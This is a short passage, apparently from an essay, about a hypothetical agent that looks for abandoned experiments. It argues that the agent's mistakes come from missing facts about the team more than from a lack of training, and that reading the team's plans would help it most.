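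Training on thousands of corrected examples could make the agent that looks for abandoned experiments better at guessing from idle time and ownership. It would still misjudge the machine with the results, because nothing it records distinguishes that machine from one the team has forgotten. Today's coding agents are better placed than this invented one because they have read a great deal about projects that people gave up or meant to return to. They probably have a usable concept of abandonment and lack only the facts about this team. Letting such an agent read the team's plans would help it more than further training.
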